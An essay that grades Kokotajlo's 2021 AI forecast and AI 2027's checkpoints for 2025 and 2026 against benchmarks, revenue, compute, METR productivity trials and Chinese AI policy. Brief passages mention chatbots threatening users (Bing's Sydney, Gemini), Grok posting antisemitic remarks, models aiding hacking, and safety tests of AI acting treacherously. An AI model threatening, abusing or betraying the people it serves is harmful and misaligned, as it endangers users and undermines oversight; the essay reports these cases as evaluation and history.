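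### Agents, games and chatbots in 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo's entry for 2025 is clearer, because he calls AI playing Diplomacy as well as human experts a new "milestone". This happened about three years early, with an AI called Cicero playing at a high level in late 2022. Kokotajlo said Cicero was "kind of cheating", since the humans didn't know one of the players was an AI. As he recalls, its developers thought people would find ways to trick it if they knew.

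The bigger mistake was the essay's route from Diplomacy to useful assistants. Assistants that can chat, browse the internet and work for long periods did arrive, but companies trained them on maths, coding and web research problems, not games. Kokotajlo told Collier that the games part was "totally wrong". He had also expected the assistants to play video games with their users. He now thinks he should have done some simple arithmetic about the business, because processing video is very expensive and the feature wouldn't bring in much revenue.

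He had noticed this weakness before most of the predicted dates arrived. When a reader asked him in February 2025 what he would change about his predictions for 2025 and 2026, he said mainly that he would put less emphasis on video games.

Judged only on outcomes, the prediction about assistants in 2026 would get full marks. Of the mechanism, only the general idea of combining language models with trial-and-error training on tasks held up. Kokotajlo also expected the longer-running models of 2025 to work in what he called "bureaucracies", systems in which several AI processes cooperate, with one calling another or checking its work. Developers now usually call these agent frameworks. Collier thought this passage stood out. Kokotajlo said he had reasoned from what the existing technology made possible and then "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

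Some smaller claims for 2025 also did well. Kokotajlo wrote that safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain by acting treacherously, and that people would find the results confusing and argue about them. Collier said this happened a lot in 2025. Kokotajlo also predicted that a LessWrong post with more than 100 points would turn out to be mostly AI-written. Neither could remember this happening, so they counted it as a miss. The claim is precise but hard to check, because someone who passes off an AI's writing as their own has no reason to admit it.

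In his passage on "chatbot class consciousness", Kokotajlo predicted that chatbots would end up talking about pain, pleasure and an unjust system rather than denying that they have feelings, because users find denials boring. In the interview he called this partly right and partly wrong. Companies did begin with stock denials, and some later moved away from them. For example, Anthropic wrote a long "constitution" to shape its model's character, and it does not train the model to insist that it has no feelings. But Collier argued that Anthropic and xAI chose their approaches for ideological reasons, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on market forces. The prediction is a hit if the test is whether people discuss feelings with chatbots, but it does worse if the test is whether chatbots complain about injustice because users reward it.

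### Propaganda and the divided internet

The essay was most wrong about politics. In the 2024 entry, Russia uses language models to produce propaganda cheaply, political campaigns train models to shift opinions, and social networks adjust their feeds to nudge people's behaviour. In the essay's 2026, the internet is divided into territories belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, and most people stay inside one of them and adopt its opinions.

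In December 2022 Kokotajlo said that he was a bit less worried about AI propaganda than before, though he didn't know why, and that it was too early to tell whether events were diverging from his story. In 2026 he told Collier that he had "basically missed" the propaganda prediction. He thought some of it had happened, but less than he had feared.

One of his explanations is that he extended a trend that then reversed. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be on the left and using their moderation rules to influence debate. He expected them to keep doing this with better AI, and conservatives to respond by building their own spaces. Instead, he thinks, this became uncool, and some of the companies switched to supporting Donald Trump.

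Kokotajlo is also unsure how wrong he was. The people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, and the platforms that could measure the effect don't share their data. He said the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone realising it, or so small that it hardly matters. If both are possible, a 0 for correctness would be too confident.

The prediction of a divided internet is easier to mark. In the essay, the Mormons create a "Christian Coalition" set of internet services, with its own email, social network, payment system and news aggregator. Under Spicer's post in February 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that this "totally didn't happen". But he added that Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Trump had created Truth Social, so perhaps things were "basically on track lol". He also noted that Twitter still had a lot of leftists, which counted against the prediction.

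Loosening a claim in this way can turn a miss into a partial hit. The original claim was about a religious group building a complete set of alternative services, and the new version is about a billionaire buying an existing social network. Both involve conservatives getting more control over part of the internet, but almost any political conflict over social media between 2021 and 2026 would have fitted that description. Musk's purchase also didn't require AI, while in the essay the expense of building AI for censorship and propaganda pushes people into a few large blocs.

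To his credit, Kokotajlo dropped the lenient version. In 2026 he told Collier that the prediction had failed because Twitter, by then called X, had not become a complete echo chamber. He said he would have claimed success if the division between X and its left-leaning rival Bluesky had gone further. That standard is reasonable, but he set it after the events, and a more generous grader could have set it lower.

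### Whether the technical claims really did better

Spicer skimmed the results and had the impression that specific technical claims were generally more accurate than claims about society. Nardo (2026) went further in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, published on 1 December 2026, arguing that the essay's technical forecasts held up while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo sees a similar pattern in AI 2027, which wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI research by mid-2026. Nardo's explanation is that people could predict AI's abilities by extending straight lines on graphs, but politics has no such lines to extend.

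Nardo's post is based on Spicer's evaluation and Kokotajlo's interview, so it isn't a separate round of marking. The hits it lists are "mostly technical", but one is about revenue, and another, which Kokotajlo himself called only partly right, is about chatbots discussing their feelings. The four misses are closer to one mistake, because they all come from a single storyline in which AI propaganda becomes powerful, persuades people, sorts them into bubbles and divides the internet. If the starting assumption was wrong, most of the rest was bound to fail.

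Differences in how easy claims are to check could also explain part of the pattern. Technical claims often come with numbers or named achievements, whereas claims about society are often vague. The table roughly sorts some of the main claims by subject and by how easy they are to check, using verdicts from 2025 and 2026.

| Claim and its year in the essay | Subject | Easy to check? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
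| Largest training run near 5×10²⁵ operations (2024) | Technical | Yes | Right |
| AI matches experts at Diplomacy (2025) | Technical | Yes | Happened in 2022 |
| Assistants grow out of game-playing AI (2026) | Technical | Yes | Wrong |
| Revenue covers training costs (2023) | Economic | Yes | Right |
| Chip shortage eases (2024) | Economic | Mostly | Wrong |
| Hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users (2026) | Social | Yes | Right, but too low |
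| Export controls on chips (2024) | Political | Yes | Happened in 2022 |
| A separate Christian internet (2026) | Political | Yes | Wrong |
| Hype begins to fade (2024) | Social | No | Disputed |
| AI propaganda on a large scale (2024 to 2026) | Political | No | Probably wrong |

Among the easily checked claims, the technical ones don't do noticeably better than the others. Both groups have clear hits, a clear miss and an event that came early. The hard-to-check claims are all social or political, and they are the ones graders argue about. So vagueness explains some of the apparent difference between technical and non-technical claims. But these are ten claims that graders found interesting enough to discuss, and a different ten could give a different answer.

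Vagueness doesn't always lower a score, either. Arb gave full marks for correctness to a remark by Clarke about AI and values that it described as "almost too vague to mean anything", and 1 out of 2 to a claim about television that it called "essentially unfalsifiable". A vague claim is hard to prove wrong, so a marker may well give it the benefit of the doubt.

Arb's study allows a bigger test, because Arb sorted hundreds of claims by subject and marked them all with one rubric. Karnofsky gives results for all claims looking at least 30 years ahead, and separately for those purely about what technology could do. Subtracting the second set from the first gives the record on claims about how technology would affect the economy and culture. The percentages leave out claims that Arb marked as ambiguous.

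| Author | Right on what technology could do | Right on other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) |
| Clarke | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) |
| Heinlein | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) |

All three did better on claims about pure technology. Together they were right on 51% of those claims and 35% of the rest. All the claims looked at least 30 years ahead, so more distant dates for the social claims probably don't explain the gap, as they might in Kokotajlo's results.

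Many claims about technology need only one example to come true, while claims about society usually need something to become common. Arb marked Clarke right about robots as crime fighters, citing a police robot that killed a suspect in Dallas and the arrival of robot police dogs. Clarke also predicted that surgeons would operate on patients a world away and that every hospital would be able to call on the best specialists. Arb knew that remote surgery existed but marked the claim wrong, with the note "Rare and dodgy". If Clarke had said only that someone would perform surgery remotely, he would presumably have scored 2.

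Kokotajlo's claim about a divided internet was harder to get right than his claim about the largest training run, whether or not politics is less predictable than technology. The internet claim required most people in several countries to change their habits, while the training claim required one company to train one model of about the right size.

Subject matter probably explains some of the difference, though. The specific claim about a Christian internet was wrong. The essay also refers in passing to "Harris' election" in 2024, which seems to assume that Kamala Harris would win the presidency, but Trump won. Kokotajlo thought he was extending trends in politics too, and wrote that the frightening effects in his 2026 entry were "natural extensions of trends" going back years. The trend in computing power continued long enough to make his number about right, but the trend in how technology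 companies treated politics reversed, partly because voters and owners reacted against it.

When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the essay's success should make her trust AI 2027, he said the amount was "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He thinks AI 2027 has to get many more technological changes right than the 2021 essay, which covered the move from text predictors to chatbots to agents. Nardo adds that politics, the economy and relations between countries will increasingly shape what happens with AI. The 2021 essay's record therefore gives the least support to the government committees, leaks and international negotiations in the later chapters of AI 2027.

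## Measuring pace against the story: AI 2027's checkpoints for 2025

Spicer's marks show how many of the 2021 essay's claims came true, but not how early or late the events were. For AI 2027, the AI Futures Project measured speed instead. On 12 February 2026 it published Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of the claims about 2025, which counted events up to the end of December 2025. They estimated that the quantities they could measure had moved at roughly 65% of the story's pace, and they thought most of the other claims were on pace.

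The forecaster writes a detailed scenario, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast, and speeds up or slows down the rest of the forecast to match. Lifland and Kokotajlo had put a lot of effort into filling AI 2027 with claims that could turn out false, and they see this extra way of forecasting as the reward.

### Stretching the calendar

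The formula for moving an event is:

new date = publication date + (scenario date − publication date) / pace

Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. An event at the start of January 2027 in the story comes 21 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, it would take 21 / 0.65 = 32.3 months and happen in December 2027. An event at the end of December 2027 in the story comes 33 months after publication, so it would take 33 / 0.65 = 50.8 months and happen in late June 2029. A takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would therefore run from late 2027 to mid-2029, as Lifland and Kokotajlo say. It would last about 18 months instead of 12, because dividing by the pace lengthens the gaps between events as well as delaying them.

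Starting in January makes the result look slightly early. In the story, coding becomes fully automatic in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 0.65 times the story's pace, that would happen in March 2028.

The formula also assumes a constant pace, but the project expects growth in training compute (the computation used to make a model) and in the number of human researchers to slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted for this with the AI Futures Model, the project's mathematical model of AI progress. They set it so that takeoff came at the stretched dates without the slowdown, then added the slowdown. Takeoff then ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The model omits the possibility that AI speeds up chip design, which would bring the dates forward. Kokotajlo's own median for full coding automation was 2029, so he wasn't relying on this method alone.

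A bigger assumption is that 2025 is evidence about 2027. Most of what happens in the story's 2025 is fairly ordinary: test scores rise, companies earn more money and data centres get bigger. In its 2027, progress speeds up enormously because AI does the research. A forecast could get 2025 exactly right and still be wrong about whether automated coding leads to a takeoff. The pace multiplier is some evidence about when the story's takeoff would start, if it does, but much weaker evidence about whether it will.

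### Test scores

Converting a missed forecast into a pace isn't straightforward, as the SWE-bench Verified checkpoint shows. AI 2027 forecast a 13-point rise to 85% by mid-2025. The actual rise was 2.5 points, which gives a pace of 0.19 (2.5 divided by 13).

You could also measure over a longer period. Epoch AI gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 80.9%, a gain of 8.9 points in nine months. The forecast was 13 points in five months, so the pace was 0.38. Or you could measure the time taken to reach 85%. The forecast was five months, but the score was still below 85% after nine, so the pace is below 0.55. The three answers would agree if scores rose in a straight line, but scores rose in jumps as companies released new models.

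The test may also have become a worse measure near the top of its range. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training and partly because many of the checks OpenAI audited reject correct solutions. Faulty checks can lower a model's score no matter how good the model is.

AI 2027's second test-score forecast for mid-2025 is for OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. Lifland and Kokotajlo leave it out of their main takeaways. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast a score of 65%, up from 38% for OpenAI's agent Operator, and noted that a typical skilled non-expert gets 70%. Epoch AI puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 72.6%. AI agents therefore reached 65% during the year, and progress was at least 0.55 times the scenario's pace.

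*Checking in on AI-2027*, the outside check from autumn 2025, covered both tests and concluded that the August predictions had come true in September, late "by weeks, not months". It used different figures. For SWE-bench Verified it used the 82% scored by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, three points short of the 85% checkpoint. A strict grader would still count that as a miss, though a small one by then. For OSWorld it used a newer version of the test, OSWorld-Verified, and argued that the two versions are interchangeable.

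Other forecasters also overestimated progress on coding. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median prediction for SWE-bench Verified was about seven points too high, while the median for OSWorld, 60%, was too low. Slow progress on SWE-bench Verified seems to have surprised most people who forecast it, so it isn't a sign that the AI 2027 team was unusually bad at forecasting.

### Revenue and valuation

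AI 2027 had the leading company earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Both figures are annualised, meaning they assume the current rate of sales continues for a year, and they are higher than the company's actual sales over the calendar year. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement on computing power and money, projected $14 billion for 2025 as a whole and $45 billion for 2026.

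At that growth rate, a factor of about 3.2 a year, revenue takes roughly a month to go from $18 billion to $20 billion. OpenAI did in nine months what takes the fictional company about ten months in the story, a pace of 1.1. The forecasters in the survey did worse than the AI 2027 team here, underestimating the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

Valuation, by contrast, grew more slowly than in the story. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the story came out and at $500 billion in October 2025, more than six months later. The leading company in the story reaches $500 billion in June, after nearly three months, and Lifland puts the pace at 0.44. This measure is quite noisy because a private company's valuation only changes when someone buys shares at a new price. If OpenAI had sold shares a couple of months earlier at the same price, the pace would have been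 about 0.6 or 0.7.

The two average to a pace of about 0.8, but customers were spending faster than the story predicted, while investors were slower to raise the price they would pay.

### Computing power

The story's claims about computing power are its most detailed. By late 2025 the fictional OpenBrain has a $100 billion network of data centres that draws 2 gigawatts of electricity and has the computing power of 2.5 million H100s, the standard AI chip of 2024. Its latest public model, Agent-0, took 10²⁷ operations to train, about 50 times as many as GPT-4.

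Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that compute had mostly grown on schedule, except possibly for the size of the largest training run. Their best guess is that by the end of 2025 no leading company had done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. If so, the largest run barely grew during the period they were grading, and its pace would be close to zero. But they say they are extremely uncertain, because the companies don't publish these numbers.

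The forecast had the same problem. Dean assumed that the world had AI chips equivalent to 10 million H100s while Agent-0 was training, that the leading company used 6% of them, and that it spent 40% of its share on training. That is equivalent to 240,000 H100s running for about eight months. If each performed 10¹⁵ operations per second and did useful work 30% of the time, the total would be a little over 10²⁷ operations. Dean described the public information behind his estimates as "scarce and uncertain". The checkpoint has a date and an exact-looking number, but a grader can only compare one estimate with another.

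### The coding time horizon

The time horizon score depends on which predicted curve is used. In April 2025 the team published a graph of how the 80% time horizon would grow in the AI 2027 scenario. Progress through the end of 2025 was 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted, but the graph contained an error found after publication. Lifland and Kokotajlo also compared progress with a central path from the April 2025 model, chosen from the paths on which a Superhuman Coder arrives in March 2027. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as that path predicted.

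There are reasons to use either number. Readers in April 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the number to use when judging AI 2027 by what it published. For forecasting, it makes more sense to use what the model actually implied. The project adds that its newer model, had it existed in April 2025, would have put the pace between the two.

Being on schedule against the corrected path is also less impressive than it sounds, because that path includes less progress in 2025 than the published graph did. It still reaches a Superhuman Coder in March 2027, so it has to climb very steeply after 2025, and that steep part had not yet come.

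### AI research uplift and METR's trial

AI research uplift, the measure that matters most for the takeoff, scored lowest. Lifland and Kokotajlo put its pace at about 0.17 times the scenario's, mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. Much of the evidence for that revision came from a METR trial.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code is public) and had worked on their project for five years on average. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each job. Because the programmers had defined the jobs beforehand, they couldn't make AI look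 good by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

They finished 246 jobs, averaging two hours each, and earned $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the jobs took 19% longer with it. The uncertainty range is 2% to 39% longer, so the trial is fairly good evidence that AI slowed the programmers down but poor evidence of how much. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would save 39% and 38% of the time, respectively. After the trial, the programmers still believed it had saved them 20%.

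The raw difference in average times was larger, at 34%. The jobs randomly assigned to AI happened to be somewhat harder by the programmers' own estimates, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew their projects very well. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and it was unreliable, so the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The researchers warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could well save time. They thought better models might soon speed up even these programmers.

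Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't know about this result when they wrote AI 2027. They have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of 2025 is about the same as their original estimate for the start of the story.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose AI 2027 estimated that AI made research 10% faster in April 2025 and forecast 25% by December, a gain of 15 points. A later revision puts the true figures at 2% in April and 12.5% in December. Measured from the original starting point, the gain is 2.5 points out of 15, or a pace of 0.17. Measured from the revised one, it is 10.5 points out of 15, or 0.7.

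Kokotajlo has said that uplift rose about as steeply as AI 2027 predicted, but from a lower starting level. If that is right, the formula for stretching dates greatly overstates the delay on this measure. At a pace of 0.17, it would turn the 23 months to the scenario's automated coding into more than 11 years. But a line with the same slope and a lower start is late by a fixed amount. Uplift reached the scenario's April level around December, so it would be roughly nine months behind, and automated coding would move from March 2027 to about December 2027. The low score does reflect a real mistake, since AI was less useful in early 2025 than AI 2027 estimated, but it is a poor guide to how fast uplift was rising.

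There was also no direct measurement of uplift at the end of 2025. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had also been in the first trial. With AI, those ten took 18% less time on tasks and the new recruits took 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges include a slowdown of up to 9%. These are speed-up factors of 1.22 and 1.04, compared with 0.84 in the first trial.

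METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. It had cut the pay to $50 an hour, and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some jobs for the same reason. One finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and jobs that AI helped most. Some programmers also found it hard to say how long a job had taken, because they did other things while the AI worked.

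The alternative is to ask people how much AI speeds them up. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, who gave a median uplift of 2 for coding. But programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had slowed them to 0.84 times their normal speed, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by as much, their real uplift would be about 1.3. Nobody knows whether they did, since they use AI differently and had better models. Either way, the figure covers only coding, and uplift for AI research as a whole would be much lower.

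The score of 0.17 comes from comparing a guess about the end of 2025 with an old guess about its beginning, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

### How the averaging changes the answer

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical claims. They averaged the claims within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave a pace between 0.58 and 0.66, depending on whether they used means or medians. Without the categories, the mean pace across the 15 claims is 0.75 and the median is 0.84.

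The difference arises because seven of the 15 claims are about computing power, where the story did well. The project prefers the category average because it thinks compute says less about the pace of AI progress than other measures do. Its main uncertainty is how capable an AI a given amount of compute will produce, and it can check capabilities more directly. This seems sensible, and it gives a lower score than the simpler method, so it doesn't look like a choice made to flatter the forecast.

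Another way to see the effect is to leave compute out. These are the paces for the other main claims, using the figures above.

| Claim for 2025 | In the story | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 1.1 |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | 0.44 |
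| Coding time horizon | Two possible curves | On or behind schedule | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| AI research uplift | Rises during the year | Ends near the assumed starting level | 0.17 |

The mean of these five is 0.59 with the corrected time horizon curve and 0.51 with the published graph. The median is 0.44 either way, about half the median for all 15 claims. Leaving out uplift because its baseline was revised raises the mean with the corrected curve to 0.69. The average is not very precise because there are only five values, and they range from 0.17 to 1.1.

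The choice of average has a large effect on the dates.

| Method | Pace | Full coding automation (March 2027 in the story) | Superintelligence (December 2027 in the story) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of categories, lowest figure | 0.58 | July 2028 | November 2029 |
| Headline figure | 0.65 | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| Mean of the 15 claims | 0.75 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
| Median of the 15 claims | 0.84 | July 2027 | June 2028 |

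The same 15 verdicts therefore imply a date for automated coding between July 2027 and July 2028. The 65% figure is too uncertain to treat as a measurement with an error of a few points. The project's August 2026 regrading, which used a partly different set of claims, gave a faster pace.

### The claims without numbers

Lifland and Kokotajlo also commented on each passage of the 2025 chapters. They gave no marks, and nobody outside the project checked their verdicts.

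They thought the passages on AI agents had held up well. In the story, companies advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito, but few people use them. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, and it struggled to find users. Specialised coding agents did much better, as the story predicted. By September, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. The story was wrong on one detail, as people made little use of agents through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. The forecasters also suspect that coding agents were slightly more reliable than they had expected.

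The story's late-2025 model, Agent-1, is "great at helping with AI research". Real models helped a lot with coding but not as much with the rest of research, and the authors count this as roughly what they meant. That verdict is somewhat at odds with their compute figures. In Dean's table, Agent-1 takes 4×10²⁷ operations to train and finishes training in February 2026, while the authors doubt that anyone had trained a model with more compute than GPT-4.5. The description of Agent-1 fits the models of 2025 partly because it is loose enough to fit weaker models than the authors had in mind.

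Several paragraphs explain how companies train a model to predict text, then to follow instructions, and then to obey a written specification of how it should behave. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that this was already true when they published, and call it an easy prediction. On Spicer's scale it would get 2 for correctness and 1 for difficulty. A grader who only counted correct sentences would give the story a lot of credit for describing the present.

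The story's late-2025 model is also a good hacker and could offer substantial help to terrorists making biological weapons. The grading rated real models as very good at helping people hack, but unclear in how well they could hack alone. For biological weapons, it cited the stricter safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted. That evidence is weaker than it may seem, because Anthropic had not shown that its model could give that much help. It introduced the safeguards because it could not rule out that they were needed.

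The clearest miss was the size of the leading company's lead. Lifland and Kokotajlo now put the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months, not the story's three to nine. They don't name a leader, and there may not be a single one if one company is ahead in coding and another in something else. This miss matters more than a wrong test score because the "slowdown" ending depends on a leading company having a few months to spare. To slow down for that long, a company with a one-month lead would have to fall behind its rivals or persuade them to slow down too.

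AI 2027 says that by late 2025 there are no longer any incidents in normal use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened people. Lifland and Kokotajlo left the verdict on this claim open, citing a potential counterexample from July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the original story limits the claim to behaviour that users didn't prompt or encourage, and Grok's posts came partly from users encouraging it and partly from the chatbot's own behaviour.

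The claim might narrowly hold under the footnote's wording. But it is a prediction that something will not happen, so a single clear case is enough to refute it, and Grok did this in public on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. A mark of 1 out of 2 would be about the highest a grader could reasonably give.

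## AI 2027's checkpoints for 2026

The chapters on 2026 are a harder test for AI 2027 than those on 2025 because they make claims about governments, jobs and public opinion as well as AI. They are also the last chapters before Kokotajlo and colleagues say their uncertainty grows substantially. The AI Futures Project graded the early and mid-2026 chapters in August. The end-of-year figures are not quite due, but company filings and share prices already settle some of them.

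### What happens in the story

In early 2026 OpenBrain is using its new model, Agent-1, inside the company, and its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. Rival models have caught up with its older public model, so OpenBrain releases Agent-1 to the public. AI 2027 compares Agent-1 to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. It knows almost every programming language but can't beat a video game it hasn't played before.

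In a footnote, AI 2027 predicts Agent-1's scores on three tests. Agent-1 gets 80% on OSWorld, about the same as a skilled non-expert. On Cybench, a hacking test, it gets 85%, matching a top professional team on tasks that take the team four hours. On RE-Bench, a set of well-defined AI research engineering tasks, it gets 1.3, matching top experts given eight hours per task.

In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its best AI company, which the story calls DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. The government then commits fully to AI. Chinese companies start sharing their research, and a new development zone opens at the Tianwan nuclear power plant to house DeepCent's data centre. Almost half of China's AI computing power and over 80% of its new chips go to the joint effort.

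In late 2026 OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much. AI has started to take jobs and has also created some. Junior software engineers are struggling to find work, while people who can manage teams of AIs are making a lot of money. The stock market has risen 30% during the year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. The Defense Department starts contracting directly with OpenBrain. AI 2027 names the type of contract but notes in a footnote that this detail is uncertain and was chosen to be concrete, a caveat it rarely gives.

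In its February grading, the AI Futures Project listed the figures it would check at the end of the year. The story has an AI research uplift of 1.9 and a leading company with $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation. The fourth figure, an 80% coding time horizon of about three working weeks, comes from the corrected path of the April 2025 model. The project's newer model, with settings chosen by hand to match the story's speed, gives about a year, roughly 17 times as long, so this checkpoint depends heavily on which model the grader uses.

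### The August 2026 regrading

On 16 August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. They used 75% as a working figure. At that speed, a leading company would reach the Automated Coder milestone in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

These dates are earlier than the story's Superhuman Coder milestone would suggest. In the story, that milestone arrives 23 months after publication. At 75% of the story's pace, it would take nearly 31 months (23 / 0.75) and arrive in October 2027. Both August dates fit if Automated Coder, the weaker milestone, comes about 20 months after publication on the story's calendar, in December 2026.

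The headline figure was 65% in February, so progress seems to have sped up. But some of the change may come from the grading, since February's plain average across all 15 claims was already 75%. The authors also made three changes to what they graded.

The graders dropped checkpoints that had expired, in particular the test scores for mid-2025 and the computing power figures for late 2025. Dropping the test scores probably raised the result, because SWE-bench Verified had a pace of only 0.19. Leaving it out lifts the mean pace of the five main 2025 claims that weren't about computing power from 0.59 to 0.69. Dropping the computing power claims lowers the result, since most of them were on schedule. They made up seven of the 15 claims, so removing them would lower a plain average much more than an average of categories.

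The August figure estimates how fast AI is moving, and it's a poor guide to how many of AI 2027's claims came true. Dropping old checkpoints makes sense for estimating current speed, but judging how accurate the April 2025 forecasts were requires keeping every checkpoint, especially the ones that went badly.

The second change was to estimate uplift separately for AI that the public can use and AI that only the companies have. In February the authors had compared one number with both of the story's figures. Splitting a low-scoring measure in two can lower a plain average. With made-up numbers, if five measures each have a pace of 0.9 and uplift has 0.2, the average is 0.78, and it falls to 0.70 if uplift counts twice. An average of categories wouldn't change. But companies use their best models before anyone else, so the internal uplift could be closer to the story than the single number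 was, which would raise the score.

AI 2027's own grading leaves out the largest Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data, which may have raised the score slightly. In the scenario, DeepCent gets a large share of China's chips because the government pools them, but the government doesn't seem to have done so. A real Chinese company would probably have less computing power than the scenario's figure, but nobody outside China has good numbers.

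### Verdicts on the early and mid-2026 chapters

Lifland and colleagues call the early 2026 chapter as a whole "very on-point", and there is some evidence for this. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI was speeding up their coding by a factor of 4 on average. Kokotajlo's estimate in August was 2, partly because employees tend to overrate how much AI helps them. If coding is twice as fast, AI research as a whole speeds up by less than a factor of 2, and the figure could easily be near the story's 1.5.

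The mid-2026 chapter, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, did worse. Lifland and colleagues say they aren't experts on China, but think they would have heard about a merger. On 1 December Nardo reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing independently.

A lenient grader could say that the whole story is running late. Mid-2026 is 15 months after publication, and at 75% of the scenario's pace those 15 months become 20, so China's change of policy would be due in early December 2026. That defense will hold for only a few more months. It's also a bit strange to apply it to a political decision, because a government can change its mind at any time, however fast AI is improving. The miss matters for the later chapters, since in the story China's joint effort is what makes the stolen model so useful to it.

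AI 2027's forecast of the gap between Chinese and American models, by contrast, was about right. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number, put Chinese models about four months behind in August. Lifland and colleagues think the real gap was larger, because a four-month gap would mean China by then had a model about as good as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, and they didn't think it did. They still consider 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power, though they say they don't have a great sense of the number.

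Company security fell short of the story. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five security levels for AI companies. In the story, OpenBrain starts 2026 at level 2 and reaches level 3 by the middle of the year, which means it can keep out organised criminals and disgruntled employees. The scale doesn't cover AI agents as attackers, so a grader has to decide how to count them. Lifland and colleagues concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI weren't secure against current agents and so didn't deserve level 3. They added that the companies might do better if graded only on protecting model weights, which matters most for the theft in the story.

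### Public concern and the survey measure

AI 2027's largest error was about public concern. In the scenario, concern rises, but the survey its authors had chosen to track it showed no increase. They wondered whether they should have picked a different measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than it had a year earlier.

A reader objected under the post that the authors were relying on a biased sample, since people who work on AI mostly hear from people who care about it. The reader said governments and AI company staff had taken seriously an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while most of the public ignored it or dismissed it as hype. One author agreed that anyone who knew nothing else should trust the survey over the authors' impressions, and suggested also looking at other measures, such as how many members of Congress talk about catastrophic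 risks from AI.

The reader has the better of this argument, I'd say, at least for grading.

A forecaster who replaces a measure after missing on it will usually find one that looks better. The miss should stay on the record, and the forecaster can add a second measure for future gradings.

The case for leaving public concern out of the speed estimate is stronger. Public attention doesn't make AI improve faster or slower, so the survey is evidence about the authors' forecasting, not about when automated coding will arrive. The same author accepted this point and noted that leaving the category out would have given a faster pace and earlier dates.

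### The end-of-year figures in December 2026

| Figure for the end of 2026 | In the story | Newest figure | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $55 billion | $81 billion (31 October) | Hit, about six months early |
| Valuation of the leading company | $2.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion or about $1.75 trillion (19 November) | Behind, with four weeks left |
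| 80% coding time horizon | About three working weeks | On course for about 6 hours by the end of the year (24 October) | Almost certainly a miss |
| AI research uplift | 1.9 | No direct measurement | Not yet measurable |

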